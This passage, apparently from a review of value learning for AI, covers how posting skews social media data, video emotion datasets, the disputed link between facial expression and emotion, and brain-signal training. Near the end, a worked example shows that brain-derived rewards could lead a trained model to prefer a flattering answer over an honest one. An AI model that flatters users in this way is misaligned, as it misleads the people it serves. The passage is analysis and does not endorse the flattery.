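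But what people want to read about is not quite the same as what they value. The slider settings matched the questionnaire answers only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.39. Someone who cares a lot about safety may not want a feed full of posts about burglaries. The experiments also tested only whether people could recognise their choices, not whether they would still like the feed after a month.

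A feed is already a selection of posts, so anyone collecting data for value learning from the posts that people saw on X gets a sample tilted towards pleasure and novelty. The tilt matters even more if developers use engagement as a training signal.

### A few people write most of the posts

One widely quoted statistic is that 10% of users write 97% of political tweets. It comes from Pew Research Center's *National Politics on Twitter* (2019). Pew surveyed 2,427 American adults with public Twitter accounts and collected the 1.1 million tweets they wrote between June 2018 and June 2019. Software classified 13% of the tweets as being about national politics, and the most active tenth of users had written 97% of those. The median user, Pew Research Center found, never tweeted about national politics at all. (A later Pew result is easy to confuse with this one. The Hill's *25 percent of adult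 Twitter users responsible for 97 percent of posts* concerns tweets on every subject.)

Posting is less concentrated in some other places. *Disproportionate Voices* (Kim and Noh, 2025) analysed 260 million comments on Naver News, South Korea's largest news site, and found that the most active tenth of commenters wrote about half of them. But the gap between the two countries is smaller than it looks, because Kim and Noh counted only people who had commented at least once, while Pew's total includes users who never mentioned politics.

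Concentration would do little harm if frequent posters thought like everyone else. Pew's survey shows that they didn't.

| View of President Trump, 2018 | US adults | Twitter users | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disapproved | 48% | 55% | 72% |
| Strongly approved | 29% | 15% | 25% |
| Everyone else | 23% | 30% | 3% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the other two. Pew did not classify what the tweets said about Trump, so the last column describes the people tweeting, not their messages. People without strong feelings about Trump made up almost a quarter of the public but wrote 3% of the political tweets, which is more striking than the tilt against him.

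Adults under 30 were 30% of users but wrote 4% of the political tweets, while people aged 50 and over wrote 73%. Bestvater, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Politics on Twitter*, later put the older group's share at 78%.

The mix of authors can also change quickly. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, used two large national election surveys to estimate who was posting on Twitter. Weighted by how often people said they posted, Democratic voters led by about 45 percentage points in 2020, but Republican voters had a modest lead by 2024, a swing of roughly 50 points. Democrats were still slightly more numerous among users as a whole. The national presidential vote moved by only about six points over the same period. A system that tracked American values through these posts would have recorded a large conservative shift, when the main change was in who was still posting.

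Attention can also be concentrated on a few accounts. *The Structure of Participation and Attention in Arabic-Language Hezbollah Discourse on X* (2026) covers 15,767 posts from about a week in March 2026. The top 1% of accounts, 81 in all, drew 61.5% of the engagement. The study covers only one topic over a short period, but it suggests that a dataset limited to popular posts, or weighted by likes, may represent far fewer people than its size implies.

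### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the 10% and the 97%, which come from Pew. Suppose that the most active 10% of a platform's users write 97% of the posts on some subject, and that 80% of these users hold a certain view. Among the other 90% of users, 30% hold it. Forty percent of the population don't use the platform, and 20% of those people hold the view.

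| Group | Share of population | Share of posts | Hold the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users | 6% | 97% | 80% |
| Other users | 54% | 3% | 30% |
| Non-users | 40% | 0% | 20% |

Assume also that every post expresses its author's real opinion, and that within each group people post equally often whichever side they take. Then the view's share of posts, of users and of the whole population is

$$\begin{aligned}
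\text{posts:}\quad & 0.97 \times 0.80 + 0.03 \times 0.30 = 78.5\% \\
\text{users:}\quad & 0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.30 = 35\% \\
\text{population:}\quad & 0.60 \times 0.35 + 0.40 \times 0.20 = 29\%
\end{aligned}$$

A view that 29% of people hold fills more than three-quarters of the posts, without anyone lying and without the software misreading anything.

Counting each author once, however much they write, lowers the estimate to 35%. That figure assumes every user posts on the subject at least once, but the median user in Pew's data never did. If only a third of the quieter users ever post on it, and their views match those of the rest of their group, counting each author once gives 42.5%.

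Weighting the posts is a more general correction. Each group's posts get a weight equal to the group's share of the population divided by its share of posts. This is 0.06/0.97, or about 0.06, for active users and 0.54/0.03, or 18, for quiet users, so one post from a quiet user counts as much as about 290 posts from active ones. In a sample of 10,000 posts, the estimate would depend mostly on the roughly 300 from quiet users. Non-users have no posts to weight, so only outside data, such as a survey that reaches them, can bring the estimate down to 29%.

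Social media posts leave out a growing share of Americans. Törnberg found that the share who use no social media rose between 2020 and 2024, by about 12 percentage points among people aged 65 and over and about 7 points among those under 30.

### How readers misjudge the crowd

People who read social media make a mistake similar to that of a program that counts posts. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,090 Americans across three studies. On average, participants thought that 43% of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments, while the platform figure was 3.1%.

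The 3.1% comes from *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022). Kumar, Hancock and colleagues collected 2.2 billion comments from January 2020 to June 2021 and ran them through Perspective, Google's toxicity software. They counted an account as toxic if at least one of its comments scored above 0.9 for severe toxicity. They chose a strict cut-off to avoid false alarms, knowing it would miss some toxic comments.

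The size of the public's error depends heavily on that choice. When Lee and colleagues lowered the cut-off to 0.8, the share of accounts rose to 13.9%, and at 0.5 it reached 33.1%, not far below the public's guess. But the lower cut-offs catch many harmless comments. Kumar and colleagues read a sample of comments that scored at least 0.5, from accounts that had never passed 0.9, and judged only 19% toxic. The true share is probably between 3.1% and 33.1%. People overestimated it at every cut-off, though perhaps not by the factor of 13 that Lee and colleagues emphasise.

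Misunderstanding the definition doesn't seem to explain the error. In the second study, participants were very good at telling which sample comments the software had flagged, but still thought 45% of accounts had posted such comments.

Participants were also nearly right about volume. They guessed that accounts with a toxic comment wrote 38% of everything on Reddit, and the real figure was 33.3%. Only about one in 40 of these accounts' comments counted as toxic. The group includes many heavy users because someone who comments thousands of times is more likely to post at least one toxic comment. Participants misjudged the number of people behind the comments. A language model trained on text without author names has the same problem, because it learns how common a kind of comment is but not how many people write it.

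This is an error about a descriptive norm, and it affects how people see one another. Lee and colleagues told some participants the real figures. Compared with a control group, these participants felt better, thought the country was in less moral decline, and realised more often that other Americans also disliked harmful content. Their general trust in human nature did not change.

### Why anger travels

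Russell wanted machines to learn from people getting upset about what others do, which is common on social media. Anger is good evidence that somebody thinks a norm has been broken, but poor evidence of how many people agree, because angry posts have an advantage at every stage.

Anger moves people to act, and research that Kim and Noh cite suggests that angry people speak up whether or not they expect others to agree. Frequent commenters on Naver News were significantly more likely than occasional ones to post hostile comments. Törnberg found that the Americans who post most about politics are those who feel warmest towards one party and coldest towards the other.

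Readers then share the posts. Kim and Noh also cite evidence that hostility towards the other side attracts more engagement than praise for one's own. A moral accusation prompts readers to take sides, and sharing it is an easy way to do so. Ranking systems that favour engagement then show the post to more people.

Small differences in sharing can compound. In another invented example, each copy of a post reaches 20 new readers. If 4% of them share it, each copy leads to 0.8 further copies on average, and the expected total, including the original, is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 copies. If 4.5% share an angrier version, an increase of one eighth, each copy leads to 0.9 further copies on average, and the expected total doubles to 10.

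Finally, readers may see more anger in posts than the writers put in. *The Tip of the Iceberg*, a paper by Lisa Oswald and colleagues about the gap between the few who post and the many who read, discusses how users tend to overestimate the moral outrage in posts (as reported in Iyer, 2025, *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*). People who label posts for a training set may well do the same.

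### What posts are good evidence of

Posts are bad at showing how many people hold a view, but they can show which considerations people raise. If a city proposes closing a street to cars, posts about it may mention asthma, deliveries, disabled parking, shop takings and children walking to school. A single post is enough to put disabled parking on a list of considerations. This makes posts useful for the first step that Liscio and colleagues describe, identifying which values are at stake, although the list will lack anything that matters only to people who never post.

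Posts also record how people argue, since replies show which reasons others accept, reject or ignore. Epstein and colleagues describe a 2023 study that applied a value detector to 11.4 million Reddit comments and built a value profile for each of 19,000 users. Users with less similar profiles tended to disagree more. A detector that often misreads single comments can be useful for building these profiles because many of its errors average out over hundreds of comments by the same person, though consistent errors, such as taking sarcasm literally, do not.

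Comparisons between communities can work for the same reason. Epstein and colleagues describe another study that used a detector trained to record whether a post supports or opposes a value, which the two systems described earlier do not do. The study found strong opposition to conformity in forums for vegans and for people who want to abolish the British monarchy. It also found that support for tradition in posts was related to how conservative a US state is, which is a useful check against a measure from outside the platform.

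Posts can also show norms shifting, often sooner than a survey that runs every few years. A researcher might notice that people have begun to apologise for a joke they used to make freely, or to rebuke others for using a certain word. But researchers can mistake a change in who is posting for a change in people's views, as with the 50-point swing on Twitter. Following the same accounts over time helps, though the people who stay on a platform may differ from those who leave.

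Language models now write or polish some posts, which makes it harder to infer people's values from them. In a 2025 study described by Epstein and colleagues, researchers had language models rewrite constructive comments from threads about homophobia and Islamophobia. The rewritten comments expressed more benevolence and universalism and less of the values that Schwartz groups under conservation, such as tradition and security. If many people edit their posts this way, an apparent change in human values may partly reflect the use of language models.

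Researchers who want a less lopsided record can also organise the discussion themselves. In *Disentangling Participation in Online Political Discussions with a Collective Field Experiment*, researchers recruited 520 Americans to discuss 20 political issues in six private Reddit communities, and tested whether social norms or incentives would get silent participants to comment. The Max Planck Society's *Online discussions* suggests rewarding first-time contributors, enforcing rules against toxicity consistently and capping the number of comments per person. A cap would stop the most active tenth of participants from writing nearly all the comments, without changing anyone's opinions.

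## Video and the reactions of viewers

A growing share of what people post online is video, and Russell counted filmed material among the records a machine could learn from. A video can supply three kinds of evidence about values. Suppose a young man films himself pushing to the front of a long bakery queue as a prank, and a million people watch the clip. The footage shows what people do when somebody jumps a queue. It also shows what the creator endorses, or at least is willing to present as fun. The viewers' reactions are the third kind of evidence, and they may include amusement, irritation or both. A system that treats the clip as one piece of evidence will confuse these facts about three different groups of people.

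Much popular video is staged, so the conduct it shows can be less direct evidence of people's values than it seems, even though nobody has to put that conduct into words. Angry customers in a video, for example, may be the creator's friends. Like a scene in a novel, a staged scene mostly shows what its maker thought viewers would believe or enjoy.

Genuine footage overrepresents unusual events because those are what people record and share, a problem Riedl also noticed in news reports of bank robberies. For *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022), Mazeika, Tang and colleagues took clips from Instagram and from Reddit communities such as IdiotsInCars, PublicFreakout and JusticeServed. A system that learned about driving from IdiotsInCars would overestimate how often drivers crash. A fixed security camera avoids staging and selection by the person filming, but it records people who never agreed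 to take part and rarely captures the reasons for their actions.

### Asking viewers how they feel

Recommendation systems often rely on viewing time because it is easy to collect, even though people can spend hours watching things that make them unhappy. Mazeika and colleagues wanted software that could predict how videos make viewers feel, so they paid people to watch short clips and report how they felt.

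Their larger dataset has 61,046 clips, averaging 14 seconds each. They removed the sound so the ratings would depend on the events, not the music. About 13 online workers watched each clip, picked the emotions it made them feel from a list of 27, and rated the strength of each from 1 to 10. Anyone who picked amusement had to pick another emotion too, because the researchers thought most internet videos were at least somewhat amusing. They kept the whole spread of answers for each clip, so a model trained on the data can learn that a scene frightens some people and entertains others.

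The second dataset compares clips for pleasantness, using 26,670 of the same videos. Workers saw two clips side by side and judged which was more pleasant. To turn such comparisons into a score, Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to give each clip $x$ a number $f(x)$, and assumed that

$$P(j \text{ is more pleasant than } i) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\left(f(x_j)-f(x_i)\right)\right)}$$

This has the same form as the choice model for the midnight scroller, with the difference between two scores in place of $\beta(d+k)$. If clip $j$ scores 2 and clip $i$ scores 1, the model gives a probability of 0.73 that people will find $j$ more pleasant. Training minimises

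$$L = -\log P(\text{the clip that the workers chose})$$

If the workers chose $j$, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. If they chose $i$, the loss is $-\log 0.27$, or about 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together and eventually reverses their order. After thousands of comparisons, the model can place any clip on a single scale, including clips that nobody has compared.

Only the order of scores on this scale means much. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so zero has no special meaning. The gap between two scores is also an unreliable measure of how strongly people preferred one clip. Workers could say whether their preference was slight or strong, but the training used only which clip they preferred. Once the model has a pair in the right order, it can therefore reduce its loss further by moving the two scores apart, even if the preference was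 slight.

| Task | Best model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Name an emotion among the viewers' three strongest | 68.9% | 11.1% |
| Pick the more pleasant of two clips | 86.7% | 50% |
| Put three or four clips in the right order | 44.6% | 17% |

On the first task, a program that always answered "amusement" would score 35.7%, so this is the fairer comparison.

Most of the success on pairs came from recognising what people were doing. The same model scored only 63.4% without first learning to identify human actions from another set of videos.

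The drop from 86.7% to 44.6% is larger than it would be if the comparisons were equally difficult. Ordering four clips takes three comparisons between neighbours. If each went wrong 13.3% of the time, at least 60% of the lists would be right. The comparisons within lists must therefore have been harder than average, perhaps because the clips were closer in pleasantness. Feeds contain many similar videos, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how well such a model would rank a feed.

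Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the workers' emotion ratings, used in place of the video, could predict which clip was more pleasant. The joy rating alone picked the right clip 51% of the time, which is about chance. All 27 emotion ratings together did so 89.6% of the time, slightly better than the best model given the video. The researchers conclude that knowing whether a clip produces positive feelings isn't enough to rank it. But joy is only one of the pleasant emotions on the list, and a clip of a sleeping kitten might get high ratings for adoration and calmness but none for joy. The result shows that joy is a poor stand-in for pleasantness. Adding up all the pleasant emotions would have been a fairer test of the broader claim.

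### A pleasant clip and a valuable one

Nine workers judged each pair of clips, and Mazeika and colleagues kept a pair only if at least eight of them agreed. This makes the labels reliable but removes most of the disagreement. Suppose that 70% of people find clip A more pleasant than clip B. The chance that at least eight of nine randomly chosen people agree is

$$0.7^9 + 9 \times 0.7^8 \times 0.3 \approx 0.20$$

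(the chance that eight would agree on B is negligible). The filter therefore drops about four in five such pairs, and the rest enter the dataset looking almost unanimous. If 95% of people prefer A, the filter keeps the pair 93% of the time. The 86.7% is therefore a score on easy questions, where nearly everyone gives the same answer.

The instructions asked workers which clip they thought other workers would find more pleasant, and asked for their own view only as a fallback, so someone who loves spiders would presumably still have put the kitten first. Most of the roughly 400 workers were American. Mazeika and colleagues warn that the ratings do not represent other cultures or individual viewers, and discourage using them in a working product.

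A deeper problem is that people value many things that are unpleasant to watch. A film about a man who spends twenty years in prison for a murder he didn't commit would lose to a clip of puppies by nine votes to none, and the pair would pass the filter easily. Yet many people would say that the film was more worth their time, and some might give money to a charity that helps wrongly convicted prisoners. Their distress at the film is evidence that they value justice, whereas distress at a clip of somebody vomiting, which might get the same low score, is not. A recommendation system that maximised pleasantness would hide both videos.

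Mazeika and colleagues reply that values come from experience and that pleasure is the least disputed of the things that are good in themselves. But even if only pleasure matters, the score is inadequate because it covers only the time spent watching. A film that leads to fewer wrongful convictions could prevent far more misery than it causes.

Their other, stronger argument is that emotions are evaluations of events in light of a person's goals, so anger at the conviction shows that it goes against something the viewer cares about. On this view, the emotion ratings are better evidence of values than the pleasantness score, since they can separate anger and shared pain from disgust. But they still don't record what the feeling is about. One viewer may be angry with the prosecutor and another with the director for taking a convict's side, and both would select "anger".

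A single set of ratings also doesn't show the order in which feelings come. If the prisoner walks free in the last scene, viewers may go from anger to relief. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Dynamic Affective Reasoning*, tried to recover such changes by dividing 15,087 of Mazeika and colleagues' clips into 36,908 segments, each labelled with its own emotion. Satisfaction often followed craving, for example, and fear often followed anxiety. No viewer rated the segments. A language model that can process video chose each label with the original raters' top three emotions as candidates, and two other models checked its work. A system trained on this data therefore learns partly from viewers' ratings and partly from models' predictions of what viewers would feel.

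### What newer models can do

Mazeika and colleagues trained specialised video classifiers, but general-purpose models can now predict viewers' feelings without training on such ratings. Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues (2025), in *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips*, compared Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with 166 Japanese viewers, whose ratings of 550 clips on 80 emotions came from an earlier brain-imaging study. On a typical clip, Gemini's ratings correlated at 0.37 with the viewers' average. When the researchers split the viewers into two groups, the correlation between the groups was only 0.31.

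This doesn't quite mean that Gemini predicts people better than people predict each other. For each emotion, Gemini's answers were compared with the average of four raters, while each group's average came from only two and was noisier. On a broader measure of whether the same clips resemble one another in the feelings they produce, the two groups of viewers matched much more closely (0.86) than Gemini and the viewers did (0.56).

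Some of Gemini's worst predictions were for scenes that depend on how people treat each other, which matter most for learning values. In one clip, a man kisses a pregnant woman's neck and then shoves her against a wall several times. Viewers reported negative feelings, but Gemini predicted that they would find the scene romantic and sexy. In a clip from another dataset, a player ignores a teammate's offer of a high-five. Viewers felt awkward, but Gemini predicted interest and admiration. Gemini did best when a single frame was enough to produce the feeling, as with a kitten or a surgical incision.

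Results from August 2026 are better but still uneven. For *E³mo-Bench*, Gao, Jia and colleagues (2026) wrote 12,314 questions about 2,524 videos, some about the emotions of people on screen and others about how a video makes viewers feel. Guessing would score about 40%.

| Questions about | One video (GPT-5.4) | Two videos compared (best model) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions shown on screen | 70.4% | 54.9% |
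| Feelings produced in viewers | 67.0% | 54.4% |

The best single model's estimates of how pleasant viewers found a clip correlated at about 0.75 with human ratings. We can't use these figures to measure progress since 2022, because the clips and questions are different. The small gap between the rows is also hard to interpret, because Gao and colleagues sorted the videos into groups using visible faces. Comparing two videos is still difficult, and a system that ranks a feed has to do it constantly.

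### Whether faces show feelings

Asking thirteen people about every clip is expensive. Filming viewers as they watch would be cheaper, but whether it could work depends on a long-running dispute in psychology.

Since the late 1960s, Paul Ekman and others have argued that a small number of basic emotions, including anger, fear and disgust, each have a characteristic facial expression that people everywhere recognise. Ekman's best-known evidence came from the Fore people of Papua New Guinea, many of whom had little contact with outsiders. They heard a short story, such as one about a child's death, and usually picked the photograph showing the expression Ekman expected.

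Lisa Feldman Barrett is the most prominent critic. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by Barrett and four colleagues, accepts that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance. But it concludes that expressions vary widely between cultures, situations and individuals, and that the same face can accompany several emotions. Barrett has said that angry people scowl less than 30% of the time. Critics also argue that giving people a few photographs or words to choose from makes them seem to agree more than when they answer freely.

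Defenders of a link between faces and feelings reply that the older studies looked for too few expressions and ignored their context. In 2021, Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues used software to analyse about six million videos from 144 countries. They reported in *Nature* that 16 kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar situations around the world. This is good evidence that expressions are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence about feelings, because the software had learned its categories from people who labelled faces, and nobody asked those on screen what they felt.

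Both sides could be largely right, as a calculation shows. Suppose that a viewer is angry 5% of the time and scowls during 30% of those moments. Suppose the viewer also scowls during 5% of all other moments, perhaps while concentrating. Then

$$P(\text{angry} \mid \text{scowl}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.30}{0.05 \times 0.30 + 0.95 \times 0.05} = 0.24$$

Seeing a person scowl raises the probability that they are angry nearly fivefold, though about three in four scowls have some other cause. A system that averaged over thousands of viewers might usefully detect that a scene makes people angry, but it should not conclude that a particular person is angry. This is one reason for the legal limits on emotion recognition. Some researchers who build such datasets now make a similar point. *From Surface to Depth* (2026), for example, describes its emotion labels as interpretations based on evidence, which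 don't settle what a person feels.

Even a correct reading of a person's face doesn't show what they are reacting to. *ReactionBench* (Zhao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could work this out from recordings of online creators watching games, films and sport. Each model saw a creator's reaction and four moments from the same video, and had to pick the moment that was on screen at the time. The best of seven models was right 50.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With only 112 questions, the true figure could be from about 42% to 60%. GPT-5 did no detectably worse when the researchers replaced the reaction with a different one, which suggests it mostly chose whichever moment looked most exciting and made little use of the face.

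The models received one frame per second without sound, so they may have lacked useful clues. The researchers also selected strong reactions from people who make reaction videos. Someone watching the same scene alone at home may barely move their face, so software trained on these reactions could misclassify a quiet viewer as indifferent.

### Values that creators endorse

To find out which values a video promotes, researchers have to look at how it presents conduct. In *The Value of Nothing*, Starovolsky-Shitrit, Neduva and colleagues (2025) studied 885 TikTok videos by 91 influencers who are popular with children and teenagers. They found many of the influencers by asking young people whom they followed. Trained annotators marked each of Schwartz's 19 values as endorsed, absent or confronted (contradicted or obstructed) in each video. The bakery prank would confront conformity to rules.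 The value detectors that score only how strongly a post expresses a value would miss that opposition.

One video can endorse one value and confront another. In an example from the dataset, an influencer who has never played tennis tries to return 50 serves from a top professional and misses nearly all of them. The annotators decided that the video endorses achievement, because he keeps trying, and confronts "face", the value of protecting one's public image, because he is happy to look ridiculous.

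The most accurate software worked in two steps. Gemini 1.5 Pro first turned each video into a written script with scenes, actions and dialogue, and then identified the values in the script. Its F1 score, weighted by how common each value is, was 0.45, compared with 0.40 when it worked directly from the video. The two-step method did better on endorsed values (0.48) than on confronted ones (0.36), perhaps because creators often reject a value through irony. The script can also omit details that are central to a video. In one video, an influencer mimed driving a car and, through trick editing, seemed to float around the room and bump into things, but the script left out the floating. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, and newer models may not need the script.

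These labels describe the video, not necessarily the person who made it. Starovolsky-Shitrit and colleagues note that many influencers depend on their videos for income and work hard to get attention. A creator who films himself handing cash to a homeless man may be generous, or may be doing it because generosity gets views. In the second case, the video is still some evidence about values, but about those the creator expects an audience to reward. The sample favors such videos even more because it includes every video that the influencers had pinned to the top of their pages.

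Schwartz's list may also omit some of the purposes of these videos. *The expression of values on social media* adds four values about communication (informing, influencing, bonding and expressing oneself) and tries them out on TikTok videos about the football World Cup in Qatar. Under Schwartz's list, a clip of rival fans singing together might be labelled as mild hedonism, even though it is mainly about strangers bonding.

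### Scoring media for the values of a society

Other researchers want to know whether a piece of media supports the values of a whole society. *MAVEN* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes six such values, based on documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights: peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom. Each value has 12 narrower indicators, such as judicial equity or freedom of assembly. A model scores an item from −2 (strongly violates the value) to +2 (strongly supports it). So far the researchers have tested the system on 1,157 combinations of image and text, mostly from news and social media, but not on video.

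MAVEN handles the film about the wrongly convicted man better than a pleasantness score does. Its rules give a positive score to an item that shows a violation in order to condemn it. An article with a photograph of the man in his cell would score well on justice if it argued for his release, even if readers found it upsetting. To apply this rule, a model has to work out whether an item is meant to condemn or endorse what it shows, which is much harder than recognising that a photograph shows a prison.

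The researchers measured how well each model agreed with the final labels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with larger penalties for larger errors. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-V came first with 0.70, followed by GLM-4.5V (0.69) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.65). GPT-5 scored 0.64. But the labels began as a majority vote among the top three models. Eight people then checked every item and changed only 15.6% of the scores for the six main values, so those three models may have scored higher partly because the labels were based on their own answers.

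The eight checkers agreed closely (0.89) when they later scored 600 of the items independently. But they had trained on the same rules and already discussed the items, so this is not evidence that the public would agree. The choice of values is also open to dispute. Six experts from four parts of the world finalized the indicators, and the main list omits tradition and religious devotion, which many people would rank near the top.

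One of the researchers works at a laboratory of People's Daily Online, the website of the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper. The paper warns that governments could use a system that scores democracy and freedom for censorship, which it calls the opposite of the system's purpose, and it recommends human review of any decision with serious consequences. Yet it also discusses how to make the method cheap enough for large-scale content moderation. Such moderation would depend heavily on how each value is defined. A photograph of a banned march could score +1 for freedom of assembly and −1 for social peace, and the system's operator would decide which score counts.

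## Brain imaging

Facial expressions are an unreliable guide to what viewers feel, so some researchers would rather measure the underlying brain activity. Brain data might also help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because knowing what Alice was thinking would settle their poker example. In practice, brain recordings are blurred, and researchers usually have to ask people what they think or feel to learn what a recording means.

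### What a scanner measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in one part of the brain become more active, more oxygen-rich blood flows there. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, typically two or three millimetres wide, and gives one number for the hundreds of thousands of neurons in each.

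The blood also takes time to arrive, so the response peaks about five seconds after the event that caused it. In a dataset used by *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), people read a chapter one word at a time, with each word on the screen for half a second. The scanner took an image every two seconds, so each image covers four new words as well as the fading response to earlier ones. A person reading "she lied to save him" would finish the sentence before the response to "lied" peaked.

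Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity in the brain through electrodes on the scalp. It is cheap, wearable and fast enough to follow changes within a fraction of a second. However, it locates signals only roughly and mostly misses structures deep in the brain, including some of those most closely linked to reward.

### Decoding a judgment

A decoder is a program that predicts something about a person's mental state from their brain activity. Suppose a participant in a scanner looks at 200 snacks and says how much they would pay for each. Let $x_{ij}$ be the activity in voxel $j$ about five seconds after snack $i$ appears, and let $v_i$ be the price the participant gives. A simple decoder predicts the price as a weighted sum,

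$$\hat{v}_i = \sum_j w_j x_{ij}$$

and training chooses the weights $w_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_i (v_i - \hat{v}_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2$$

The first sum is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, with a strength $\lambda$ that researchers choose. With thousands of voxels and only 200 snacks, a decoder without this penalty could match every price perfectly by fitting noise. Researchers then test the decoder on snacks they left out of training. To decode a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether an act was wrong, they turn the weighted sum into a probability.

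Decoders of this kind can work well on averages. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) used recordings of 123 people watching 28 emotional video clips. The decoder predicted how pleasant people rated each clip, and its predictions correlated with the actual ratings at 0.86. When the researchers had it predict an arbitrary property of the clips' descriptions instead, the correlation fell to 0.07, which suggests that the decoder was not just fitting noise. But they first averaged the recordings over all 123 people, which cancels much of the noise and hides any disagreement. The result doesn't show that a decoder could predict how one viewer felt, and people may not value a clip they find pleasant.

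A more basic limit is that the snack decoder was trained on prices the participant stated, so at best it can predict what the participant would say. If it predicts one dollar and the participant says three, the natural conclusion is that the decoder is wrong. To conclude instead that the participant is wrong about their own preferences, a researcher would need a reason to trust the scan more, and the training data can't provide one. Trusting the scan over the participant would be another of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions.

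### Neuroscience as a starting point

Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, propose using neuroscience's general findings about human motivation as the AI's starting assumptions, the $P(v)$ of the Bayesian formula. The AI would refine these assumptions by watching and talking to people, without scanning the brains of those whose values it is trying to learn.

A follow-up paper, *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018), suggests dividing human values into three layers. The first is reward systems that people may share with all mammals (play, grief, fear, rage, seeking, lust and care). The second is human elaborations on these, such as storytelling and giving gifts, and the third is what people have worked out through thousands of years of deliberation and culture. A household robot that started with "care"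 on its list would have less trouble interpreting the behavior of a parent who gets up at 3am for a crying baby, because it wouldn't have to give much weight to the possibility that the parent enjoys being awake at that hour.

Good starting assumptions reduce the number of examples an AI needs, and so the number of harmful mistakes it makes while learning. If each observation doubles the odds an AI gives to the correct account of a person, an AI that starts at odds of 1 to 8 needs three observations to reach even odds. One that starts at about 1 to 1,000 needs ten, and one that starts at 1 to 1,000,000 because of a mistaken theory needs twenty.

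Sarma and colleagues want researchers to check the neuroscience first because of the harm a mistaken theory could do. By 2015, the Open Science Collaboration had repeated 100 psychology studies and found a statistically significant effect in only about 36% of the repeats. Sarma and colleagues propose that researchers nominate "linchpin" findings, on which many others depend, and use structured debate to agree on which to repeat. They also want to settle linchpin disputes, including the one between Barrett and those who believe that evolution built distinct emotions into the brain. If Barrett is right that people largely construct their emotions, the list of seven mammalian systems could be a poor starting point.

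Checking the findings first seems clearly right, but they may not add much even if they hold up. Pretraining, which was much less relevant to AI design in 2017, already exposes language models to an enormous amount of evidence that parents love their children. The shared emotions are also the part of human values that people argue about least. Supporters and opponents of immigration all feel fear and care, but they disagree about whom to fear and whom to care for.

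### Reinforcement learning from human brain

*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026), a theoretical paper, proposes using brain recordings directly to train large models. Donoso works for a neurotechnology company.

The argument uses three quantities that change over time $t$. $B(t)$ is everything that happens in a person's brain, $A(t)$ is what the person observably does, and $B^*(t)$ is what instruments record of the brain. Voluntary actions start in the brain, so somebody who knew $B(t)$ completely could work out $A(t)$, but not the reverse. For example, an annotator could rate an answer four out of five while certain, torn or bored. Donoso hypothesizes that $B^*(t)$ contains some of the information missing from $A(t)$.

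Brain activity $B(t)$ almost certainly contains more information than the action $A(t)$. But developers would have only the recording $B^*(t)$, which can easily be less informative than an action. Asking annotators whether they were torn may work better than looking for hesitation in brain images taken every two seconds. Donoso accepts a sensible test from earlier work, under which brain data is worth collecting when it costs less than behavioural data or when behaviour can't reveal the information.

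Donoso calls the method "reinforcement learning from human brain". It extends ordinary preference training as follows.

1. Annotators read a model's answers and rate them as usual, while wearing an EEG cap or lying in an fMRI scanner.
2. Researchers extract a signal from brain regions involved in valuation and reduce it to one number per answer. Candidates include the ventral striatum, a deep structure that responds to expected rewards, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead whose activity tracks how much people value things.
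3. Another model learns to predict this number, so that training can use answers nobody has read in a scanner.
4. The developer trains the language model to raise the average value of

$$r(x,y) + \alpha\,B^{\text{valuation}}(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the user's question, $y$ is the model's answer, and $r(x,y)$ is the score from a standard reward model trained on ratings. $B^{\text{valuation}}$ is the number derived from brain data, and $\alpha$ is its weight. The last term keeps the model from drifting too far from its original version. In that term, $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the new and original models give to the answer, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the model of the midnight scroller.

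With $\alpha$ at zero, this is ordinary preference training. Suppose a user asks whether their short story is any good. Annotators rate an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, but the flattering answer produces a stronger brain signal, 0.9 against 0.2. Ignoring the last term, the flattering answer scores higher once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.29. Whether that improves the model depends on whether the annotators' brain signals are a better guide to what they value than their ratings are.

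Donoso presents the signal as a supplement to ratings, though it might also reduce the number of ratings needed. Developers could also use signs of confidence to give more weight to ratings that annotators were sure about, and signs of surprise to pick out answers to review again. Both uses seem safer than adding the signal to the reward, because the ratings would still determine which answer is better.

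### Training on scans of moral judgment

In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) tried the most direct approach, training language models on brain data. They used fMRI scans of people who read short scenarios and rated how wrong each action was on a four-point scale. Software had reduced each image to activity in 1,024 regions. They trained models to predict this activity from the scenario's text, to answer questions from a moral benchmark called ETHICS, or to do both.

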